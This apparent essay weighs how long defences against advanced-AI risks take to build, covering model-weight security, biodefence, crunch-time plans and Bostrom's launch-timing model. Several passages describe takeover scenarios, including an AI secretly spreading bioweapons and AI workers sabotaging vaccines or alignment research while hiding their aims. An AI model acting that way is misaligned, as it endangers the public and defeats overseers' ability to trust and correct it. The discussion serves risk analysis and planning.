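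The design also physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would slow a thief even if every other defence failed. At one megabit a second, for example, copying a 1.5-terabyte model would take about 139 days, giving guards time to notice.

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, began work in March 2025 and aims to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. Chip features take years to develop, and a company cannot influence a chip's design once the manufacturer has settled it. The task force therefore wants AI companies to do the slow work first, so that they could switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. Doing this work early costs money but hardly slows research.

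Even so, the target date may be too late. The task force mainly intends SL5 for a company close to fully automating AI research, which the AI Futures Project now expects in 2027. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo judged that the United States was still years away from being able to protect its AI from hostile states, and proposed a national effort of two to three years. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, so Nevo suggested first building small prototypes that could run a model but not train one. A company could move its model there in an emergency if it discovered after training that the model would be dangerous if stolen.

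Military equipment takes even longer to build. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles. Construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for weapons programmes and one for science. Planners could order a submarine for use until late this century because they could roughly guess what science would make possible in that time. AI has made such guesses much less reliable. If predictions of complex protein structures had kept improving at their 1994–2016 rate, they would have reached their present accuracy in the 2070s. A rival's AI might similarly find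 a way to track submarines before the newest one leaves the shipyard. Generous and colleagues would rather prepare many different means of retaliation than repair each weakness in the old ones, because an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once.

### What would be ready in two, ten or twenty years?

The table shows how far each defence might get if governments and companies began, or continued, serious work at the end of 2026. It assumes present working speeds, with no large contribution from AI labour. "Partly useful" means an unfinished defence would still do some good.

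| Defence | How it acts | Lead time | AI in 2 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Remedy | About 2 years | Partly useful | Finished | Finished, if renewed |
| Screening of DNA orders | Avoidance | 1 to 3 years (estimate) | Partly useful | Finished | Finished, perhaps outdated |
| Pathogen detection | Remedy | 3 to 5 years (estimate) | Partly useful | Finished | Finished |
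| Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs | Defence or remedy | More than 6 years | Too late | Partly useful | Finished, if research succeeds |
| Germ-killing light and filters | Defence | More than 10 years (estimate) | Partly useful | Partly useful | Finished |
| Hardened infrastructure | Defence and remedy | 5 to 15 years (estimate) | Partly useful | Partly useful | Finished |
| Protection of model weights | Limits spread | 3 to 4 years | Partly useful | Finished | Finished |
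| Major military systems | Avoidance | 10 to 11 years | Too late | Partly useful | Finished |

The figures for equipment, model weights and military systems come from the records and plans above, and the one for medicines is a minimum based on the bandage. The four marked as estimates are not based on any finished programme and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error that large would still leave a new vaccine or submarine too late in the two-year column, but it could change several entries in the ten-year one.

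Defences described as "partly useful" also differ widely in how much they protect before they are complete. Air filters in one school protect that school even if no other building has them. Partial security for model weights stops criminals but may do little against a foreign intelligence service, which can look for the gaps. If advanced AI may come soon, defences that work piece by piece deserve some preference over those that work only when complete.

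### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Lead times matter a great deal to Vitalik Buterin's critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, AI systems that have secretly turned against people spend months covering the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 they quietly infect almost everyone with biological weapons, then trigger them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI's powers soar while everyone else's defences barely improve. He finds this inconsistent because medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

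By Buterin's rough estimates, better air might cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be just about enough, but with a 10-fold cut each case would still lead to more than one other.

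The result also depends heavily on how many people and buildings the measures reach. If each measure reaches a random half of them, better air cuts transmission to a quarter in half the cases and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Average transmission then falls to five-eighths, a reduction of only 1.6-fold. The other two measures give reductions of 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold, and all three together give about 2.9-fold. That would roughly hold the original strain of Covid-19 steady but not stop anything more infectious. At 90% coverage, the combined reduction is about 11-fold. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the second half of the rollout, which would be the hardest part to finish before 2030.

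Buterin accepts that many of these measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, and says that his arguments become stronger as timelines get longer. The table supports this, since filters and detection would be patchy in two years and could be widespread in twenty. His argument also allows for imperfect defences. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

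Buterin's argument also requires that the leading AI not control the local authorities that run physical security, not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not persuade people that defence is unnecessary. He expects software eventually to favour defenders, because developers with equally good AI could find the flaws before releasing a program. The evidence for this is thin, since it includes a trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool. Experience in 2026 supports his view on finding flaws, but not yet on repairing them. To counter persuasion, he suggests giving people their own AI to check what other AIs tell them. If time is short, he thinks equipping politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough.

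### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), AI 2027's lead author, agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defence and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. But he sees no inconsistency in the scenario. In it, the cures of 2029 come from the leading AI systems, which by then have absorbed or crushed their competitors. People would be asking the AI that plans to kill them to design their filters and vaccines, and it could supply many defences while neglecting those that would stop its plan.

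In the discussion that followed, Tom Davidson proposed a way to catch this. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed a good idea that the AI should have found but left out, the company could treat the omission as a warning sign and train against it. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would agree on what the omission meant. OpenAI, for example, does not pursue all the reforms that outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, and most people do not conclude that it is plotting one.

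An independent AI could build the defences instead, but it would have to be both trustworthy and close behind the leader. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be too long in a fast takeoff, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another. Even then, he expects that making an AI trustworthy would by itself delay a company by more than three months. The best open-weight models of 2026 were often less than six months behind, so the lag alone does not rule out Buterin's picture, but those models may not be trustworthy.

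Davidson thinks that being six months behind might not matter much for defenders, because a takeover would itself need years of physical construction. This seems right for an AI that needs an army of robots, since defenders would still have most of those years to respond. The argument is less reassuring about a virus, which an attacker could make in one laboratory while defenders were still fitting out millions of buildings.

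Defences installed before the most dangerous systems exist avoid much of this problem. For example, a filter fitted in 2027 does not depend on the honesty of an AI in 2029. Tools against persuasion are harder to prepare in advance. Kokotajlo suspects that nobody in the scenario could build good ones until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, doubts that people would act early even if they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging those delusions, and noted that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. The history of the mask stockpile supports him. Buterin shows that defence could be much stronger than the scenario allows, but he does not show that it would be, and his case is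 weakest for a takeover in the next few years.

### Does slow change hurt defenders more than attackers?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of automated AI research seriously. But a new drug, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials. If discovery took one year and trials took seven, an AI that made discovery instant would save one year out of eight.

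Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks, and call it the most neglected part of the work today. They do not conclude that existing institutions should stay as they are. Once people know that trials are the bottleneck, they can look for ways to make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

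Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such bottlenecks irrelevant. That may be true of some bottlenecks. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects without a trial, but a regulator would still have to trust the prediction. The disagreement matters less than it seems for anyone planning defences now, because present lead times apply at least until such an AI exists.

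The AI Futures Project also argues that careless users adopt AI quickly even when careful ones are slow. In July 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Attackers can be similarly careless, because a criminal whose AI tool fails nine times in ten can try again, while a hospital cannot use a tool that switches off the wrong machine once a year. Nevo likewise expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly, because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they change a critical system.

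Defenders are at a disadvantage even if they are no slower than attackers, because one attacker may be enough to cause a disaster, while every potential target needs protection. Suppose a hundred criminal groups and a hundred hospitals each take two years on average to adopt a new AI tool, with the same chance of starting each week. The first criminal group will start after about a week, but it will take nearly six years for 95 of the hospitals to do so.

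Defenders have also tended to wait for visible harm. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of cars and began to fall only around 1970, after complaints about car safety had peaked in 1965. Seat belts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving then cut deaths even as traffic grew. Society could learn this slowly without catastrophe because no single crash could kill millions of people.

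Attackers have bottlenecks too. A terrorist with an excellent AI adviser still has to obtain materials, grow a virus and test it without getting caught, and most groups that adopt such a tool will never manage a serious attack. States that want new weapons face the same delays in shipbuilding and budget approval as the states they threaten. Slow change therefore hurts defenders most when thousands of organisations must act to stop an attack that needs only software or a small laboratory.

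Some defences need far fewer decisions. Protecting the most capable models is expensive, but only a handful of companies hold them, so millions of people do not have to change what they do. Governments can sometimes reduce the number of decisions in other fields. FAS proposes requiring any infrastructure operator that receives federal emergency funds to keep a reusable respirator for each critical worker, and suggests that the same money could come with requirements for better ventilation and germ-killing light. One rule would reach thousands of power plants, hospitals and water companies that might otherwise each spend years deciding whether to act.

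## Can AI do the defensive work in the final months?

The lead times for vaccines, air filters and secure data centres are based on people doing nearly all the work. Once AI can replace AI researchers, it may also be able to do much of the thinking that defence requires, and a company could run many thousands of copies at once. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra described how companies might use this labour during "crunch time", her term for the period between the automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence too powerful for people to control. They would move as much AI labour as they could from building better AI to protecting people against it. She thinks crunch time might last about twelve months by default.

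### A workforce for defence

Some of this labour would go into alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. The first automated researchers would look for ways to make the next generation honest and open to correction, and that generation would do the same for its successors. Other copies would search power grids and weapons systems for security flaws and fix the flaws before attackers found them. In biodefence, AI could design pathogen detectors and medicines, and capable robots might speed up the manufacture of masks. AI might also improve collective decisions, for example by finding policies that most of a divided public would accept, or by helping rival states divide the resources of space before anyone can seize them.

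Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of using AI for defence in their public safety plans, though some are vaguer than others about a distinct crunch time. Wiblin, her interviewer, points out that relying on a dangerous technology for protection against itself sounds circular. Cotra replies that people have often done this. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. But the police had decades to adapt to cars, while defenders in crunch time might have a year to adapt to many new technologies at once.

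The plan can work only if the window is long enough to use, people can trust AI with the work, and companies will devote scarce computing power to defence during a race.

### What fits into three months or two years

Faster intellectual work shortens only part of most projects. Suppose AI does this work thirty times as fast as people do, while trials, factories and legislatures keep their present pace. The table applies this assumption to four hypothetical projects in which the intellectual work ends before the slower stage begins.

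| Project | Thinking by people | Thinking by AI | Trials, building or law | Total with AI | 3-month window | 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better test of an AI's aims | 30 months | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | Finished | Finished |
| A vaccine for a new type of virus | 12 months | 12 days | 15 months | 15.4 months | Too late | Finished |
| A treaty with inspections | 6 months | 6 days | 18 months | 18.2 months | Too late | Finished |
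| Air filters in most buildings | 3 months | 3 days | 11 years | 11 years | Too late | Too late |

AI shortens the first project from 31 months to two, but the treaty only from 24 months to about 18. If AI thought another ten times faster, the vaccine would arrive just 11 days sooner. Fitting the vaccine into a three-month window would require cutting trials and manufacturing to about 11 weeks, perhaps by building the factory and agreeing on the trial rules years earlier.

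MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this kind of unevenness. AI should speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because those fields can advance through reasoning or simulation. Political decisions may speed up much less. They suggest that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

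A longer window helps even with work that needs only thinking, because the AI workforce would be growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, if recent trends in chips and efficiency continued, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year after it matched human effort. At 25-fold a year, it would roughly double in three months and grow 625-fold in two years. The two-year window would provide about 500 times as much labour in total as the three-month one, though it is only eight times as long.

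More than half of that labour would come in the last three months, when the AI systems doing it would be most capable and hardest to check. The calculation also depends on AI improving at full speed, but a company that moved most of its automated researchers to defence would slow that improvement.

### Will the useful skills arrive in time?

If AI went from ordinary to superintelligent within days or weeks, the period when it could help with defence would end before anyone noticed it had begun. Cotra's plan needs that period to last at least six months to a year, and some warning that it is about to begin. She would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every few months, not only when they launch a product. She would also like them to report what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, which would show how far people had dropped out of the process. METR's work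 inside Anthropic gave outsiders a little of this evidence in November 2026.

AI could also gain skills in an order that makes defence harder. An AI might be superb at making other AI learn faster but useless at everything else. For six months, a company could know that crunch time had started and still have no AI able to design a vaccine, until its narrow systems happened to find a method that quickly produced general superintelligence. Or a specialised model might learn to design viruses before any model understood medicine and society well enough to plan a response.

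Present models give some idea of which work would benefit first. Cotra said that AI already greatly helped her friends who do machine learning research, but was much worse at her own work of writing and deciding on grants. Much alignment research resembles ordinary AI research, so it should speed up early. Moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design may lag, because AI is easiest to train where developers can quickly recognise success. For the same reason, AI might design an excellent new mask for biodefence but be little help in making ten billion of them. Someone can judge the design in an afternoon, but needs a year to find out whether an AI can manage the thousands of workers and robots that produce the masks.

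Cotra's partial remedy is to have the automated researchers fill these gaps. AI that is good at AI research could train another system to be good at biodefence, but this training would use up part of the window.

### Can people trust the work?

An AI with aims of its own might deliberately do defensive work badly. Wiblin suggested that this would be a problem mainly for alignment research, but Cotra thinks it would affect nearly everything. An AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon later would have a reason to weaken their vaccines. One that was hiding its aims would have a reason to stop people from reasoning more clearly. Developers can monitor AI workers and check what they produce, but checking takes time, and too little checking could let the AI gain the power to take over.

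Cotra is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early systems that aren't yet far more capable than people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, is more pessimistic. In a comment that Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people and AI working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept that answer.

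Soares's objection would apply even if no AI sabotaged anything. Developers under pressure want to hear that their next model is safe, and an AI trained on human approval may give them an argument they like even if it is wrong. In other fields, tests can expose such mistakes. A vaccine trial shows whether people fall ill, and an attempted attack shows whether a software patch holds. But the decisive test of an alignment method may come only when the AI is too powerful to correct. The plan is therefore most convincing for cyberdefence and parts of biodefence, and least convincing for alignment, on which the rest of the plan depends.

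### Would companies give up the computing power?

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies never really carry it out. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. That could be more safety work than it had ever done, while the other 99,900 built the systems that people needed protection from. When she spoke, no leading company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect. While one company uses its chips for vaccine work, a rival may be using its own to build a better model.

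Large companies also find abrupt changes difficult. Cotra would prefer them to steadily raise the share of AI labour devoted to safety beforehand, so that the final shift is smaller. A government could order them to use half their computing power for safety, but inspectors would have to decide what counted as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and a better product. Companies that agreed among themselves to devote half might break antitrust law.

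Outside funders could pay for some of the work. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker where Cotra worked at the time, spent more than 80% of its grant money on salaries, and she thought most of it might eventually go to AI labour. But the leading company might keep its best model to itself, or charge a huge price because it could use the same chips for its own research. A funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, though the chips would be of little use without an up-to-date model to run on them.

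Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time began, which would push them to keep selling access, though accelerating progress could later widen the gaps. The funder might also hesitate. At Coefficient Giving, a grant could pass through as many as four layers of approval, and a funder that spent $10 billion on a false alarm might have no money left for a real emergency.

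### Greenblatt's plans

How much of this work a company could do depends on how long it can slow down before a rival overtakes it. In October 2025, Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, grouped the possible scenarios by how much political will supports them. The table adds examples of work that could be done in the time available, based partly on the lead times of particular defences.

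| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperating internationally | About 10 years | Long research programmes, clinical trials, new factories, treaties |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused alignment research, secure data centres, vaccines already in development |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Alignment research by AI, software repairs, a rapid handover to AI |
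| D | A small, poorly supported team inside a company | Almost none | Getting what safety research it can from AI with little computing power |
| E | Nobody | None | Persuading leaders to take the danger seriously |

Plans C and D both lead towards a handover, which Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes as letting AI do nearly all the work of building its successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. The paper argues that the safest time for it is when AI is only slightly more capable than the task requires. In Plan C the handover would have to be quick, and Greenblatt expects it might be "janky".

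*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises more detailed advice from Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company prepares until AI has roughly tripled the productivity of research labour. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's gain was at least fourfold by autumn 2026, which would put it past this point. AI at this level is very useful for safety work but could also do serious harm if it has hidden aims. Under the plan, the company keeps improving its AI until the AI can take over the safety research. The company then stops improving it, spends most of its lead making it trustworthy, and saves the rest so that the AI does not have to rush after the handover.

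If the company stops later, it gets more safety research out of each month of its lead, because its AI is better by then. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, a six-month pause yields 18 months' worth of research. If AI makes it twenty times as fast, the same pause yields ten years' worth. But by waiting, the company accepts more danger while it develops the better system.

AI could also help gain more time, for example by inventing ways for countries to check each other's data centres. Some alternatives to a handover would need far longer, such as copying human brains into software so that human minds could work at the speed of AI. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which makes it very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C.

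Greenblatt and Larsen think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of Plan C, even if a company follows their advice. They also expect real companies to be less careful. Capabilities would probably rise too quickly, and people would lose track of events without deciding to hand over control.

Both helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a version of Plan A, with superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040. The scenario keeps the plan letters but changes some of the definitions. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the group's estimates. Eli Lifland supplied those in the middle two columns, and the last column gives the range across five of the scenario's authors. Takeoff here means the period from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over.

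| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slowdown agreed with China and verified | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation buys time | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

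Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than Plan D, but its chance of success is 15 percentage points higher. On these numbers, a company that used crunch time well could improve its odds considerably without lengthening it much. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than the others. He puts the risk of takeover under Plan A at 28%, four times the 7% that Greenblatt gave in 2025, perhaps partly because Greenblatt's version allowed ten years.

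The people who proposed the best plan think it is the least likely. Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the attitudes of company leaders and staff matter most. In the 2026 estimates, the race is still the most likely path.

### Which problems can wait for later AI?

Some people conclude that only alignment deserves attention now, because nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and it can solve everything else if it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to AI. For example, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until AI can search far faster. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late, although a few people should still develop expertise in them.

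The reasoning fails when a problem arises before the AI that could solve it. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence once it was developed, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of such a coup to come before the risk of AI takeover, since it would be easier for AI to take power with the help of people who already had some.

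The chance to solve other problems comes before the problems themselves. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly sixty years. Political terms and chief executives' tenures last for years, so whoever is in charge when crunch time begins will probably still be in charge when it ends. For example, a president who takes office in January 2029 would serve throughout a twelve-month crunch time that began in 2030.

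Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them, because a fifth would be enough for great security and wealth. They could agree in advance that the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty and share the gains. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that offer, and it might have little reason to keep an earlier promise unless the agreement could bind it.

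People can also prepare so that AI's help comes sooner. They can collect good data, define questions clearly and remove rules that stop officials from using advanced AI. A ministry whose procurement review takes six months would get no help from AI in a three-month window. Officials need time to learn what these systems do well and when to doubt their advice.

Acting early is also risky, because people may prepare for the wrong thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main developments. A detailed treaty written now for the AI systems of 2035 might make little sense by then. This is a reason to focus on preparations that would help in many scenarios, such as improving government decision-making and limiting any small group's power.

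### Is unfinished research wasted?

A ten-year project started in 2026 may still be worthwhile even if automated researchers arrive in 2028, because they could continue it from wherever people had left it. Suppose a problem requires twenty years of human work and AI works sixty times as fast as people. Starting from nothing, AI would need four months, which is too long if only three are available. If people had already done five of the twenty years, AI would finish the rest in three months.

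In this example, five years of human work saves one month of crunch time. If AI worked 600 times as fast as people, the same work would save only three days. Early research therefore saves the most time in fields where AI is only moderately faster than people. These may include fields where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. Early research may also save more time than calculated here if part of the work is an experiment that has to run for years.

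Early research also produces clear questions and trains people to judge the answers. A company in a hurry will probably assign its AI to problems that someone has already defined. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the main limit on safety research once AI is capable enough, because the AI would have to wait for people to understand its work well enough to rely on it. Ten more people with years of experience in the field could then be worth more than another million copies of the AI. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* therefore advises a leading developer to spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including preparing to get safety research out of AI.

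Physical defences are different, because AI cannot do most of the work of finishing a half-built factory just by thinking. Cotra suggests that people specialise now in the work that will be hardest for AI to do when time is short. Her main example is stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

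## When is delay worth its cost, and how long should it last?

A delay before superintelligence would give people time to fill stockpiles and to study AI systems before relying on them. It would also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could break out in any year of waiting.

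### Weighing state risk against transition risk

Damon Binder built a simple mathematical model of this choice in 2021. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction (a state risk) from causes such as nuclear war, and can build superintelligence at any time. If the system has the aims its builders intended, it permanently removes the state risk; otherwise, everyone dies. Safety research reduces this second danger, a transition risk, each year.

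Call the background danger λ a year, and the risk of launching after *t* years *r*. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *r*)

Waiting longer shrinks the first factor and raises the second. If safety work reduces *r* at a steady rate *k*, the product is highest when

*r* = λ / (λ + *k*)

People should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. Suppose the risk of launching falls by 10% a year, which makes *k* about 0.105, and the background danger is 0.1% a year. People should then launch when the risk reaches 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. With a background danger of 0.5% a year, they should launch at 4.5%, after 14 years.

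A government that cares mainly about its own survival would be less patient. If it saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, it would launch after only eight years, once the risk of launching fell to 8.7%. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5% would lead this government to launch immediately, although humanity would do better if it waited. But without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later at the higher risk of 8.7%. Publication does harm only if something, such as an agreement with other countries, would have stopped the launch in those three years.

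### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people now alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have. If superintelligence added only 20 years to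 people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. A launch after *t* years gives the average person this many expected years of life:

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *r*) / *m*₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the years that follow. To find the best date, differentiate with respect to *t*, set the result to zero and divide by e^(−*m*₀*t*):

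1 + *kr* / *m*₁ − *m*₀(1 − *r*) / *m*₁ = 0

The first two terms are what a little more waiting gains, namely the extra time lived before launch and a safer launch. The third is what it costs, through people who die before the launch and miss the long life it would probably have given them. Solving for *r* gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

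This threshold is 18.6% when *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and the risk falls 10% a year. At a risk of 20%, each year of delay gains roughly 30 expected years of life and loses 28, so waiting is barely worthwhile. At a risk of 10%, it gains 16 and loses 32. Delay is justified until the risk falls to the threshold, which takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from one of 50%.

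| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The delays in the table are Bostrom's, except that he printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the error, and the formula gives 31.4. Very fast safety progress shortens the best delay because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it too because waiting achieves little. With no progress, *k* is zero and the threshold returns to 97%.

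Other assumptions change the best delay by a year or two in the example that starts at 20% and falls 10% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If, in addition, people value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, it rises to 1.1 years. Most people seem to have this last preference, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

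### How many people die while the world waits?

AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. If it doubled *m*₀ to 1/20, the threshold would rise to about 32%. People facing a 20% risk would have no reason to wait, and those facing 50% would wait 4.3 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates at this stage would more likely be an increase, because new medicines need long trials before they save many lives.

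However, the original death rate is already too high for this purpose. If one person in 40 died each year, the world would lose over 200 million people a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most deaths come near the end of that time, whereas the model spreads them evenly.

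With a death rate of 0.75%, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 6%, and a starting risk of 20% justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be closer to ten years because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the death rate were doubled to 1.5%, the same starting risk would still justify a delay of about five years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone with a 6% chance of dying within the year should accept a launch risk of up to 36%. A healthy 20-year-old already has a death rate as low as superintelligence would bring, so for now they gain almost nothing from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to its worst-off members, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait.

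### Why a late pause does more

The basic model assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn much faster once they had the finished system to study, because they could probe its weaknesses, adjust it directly and use its own abilities in the work. Progress would then slow as they ran out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, it falls to 13.9% after the first 3.6 months, to 10.5% after another year, and only to 8.1% after five more years. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5% a year. If death rates double during the pause, the best length falls to 6.6 months.

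Bostrom's model also lets people choose how fast to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take ten years, during which the risk would fall 5% a year from 20%. In the model, it is better to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch is then 10.5%, instead of 8.3% after the slower route and a short pause, but the launch comes nine years earlier.

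The second half of that advice has much better support than the first. The model includes only progress in making AI safe, but people could also use the ten years it skips to install air filters, develop vaccines and strengthen the institutions that might stop a coup. A long approach followed by a pause would provide both these defences and the progress in AI safety.

Developers also don't need to fix the length of a pause in advance if tests can show how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models a developer who starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and who runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In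 another, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. The developer does better with testing in both scenarios, but only because it is free to act on a bad result.

### Who counts besides people now alive?

Bostrom's calculation treats human extinction as bad only because it kills the people who exist at the time. Commenting online on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka called this stance "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, and the species would probably have died out long ago. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that even people who think only of those now alive care about more than their own years of life, including their children's happiness and the world's survival.

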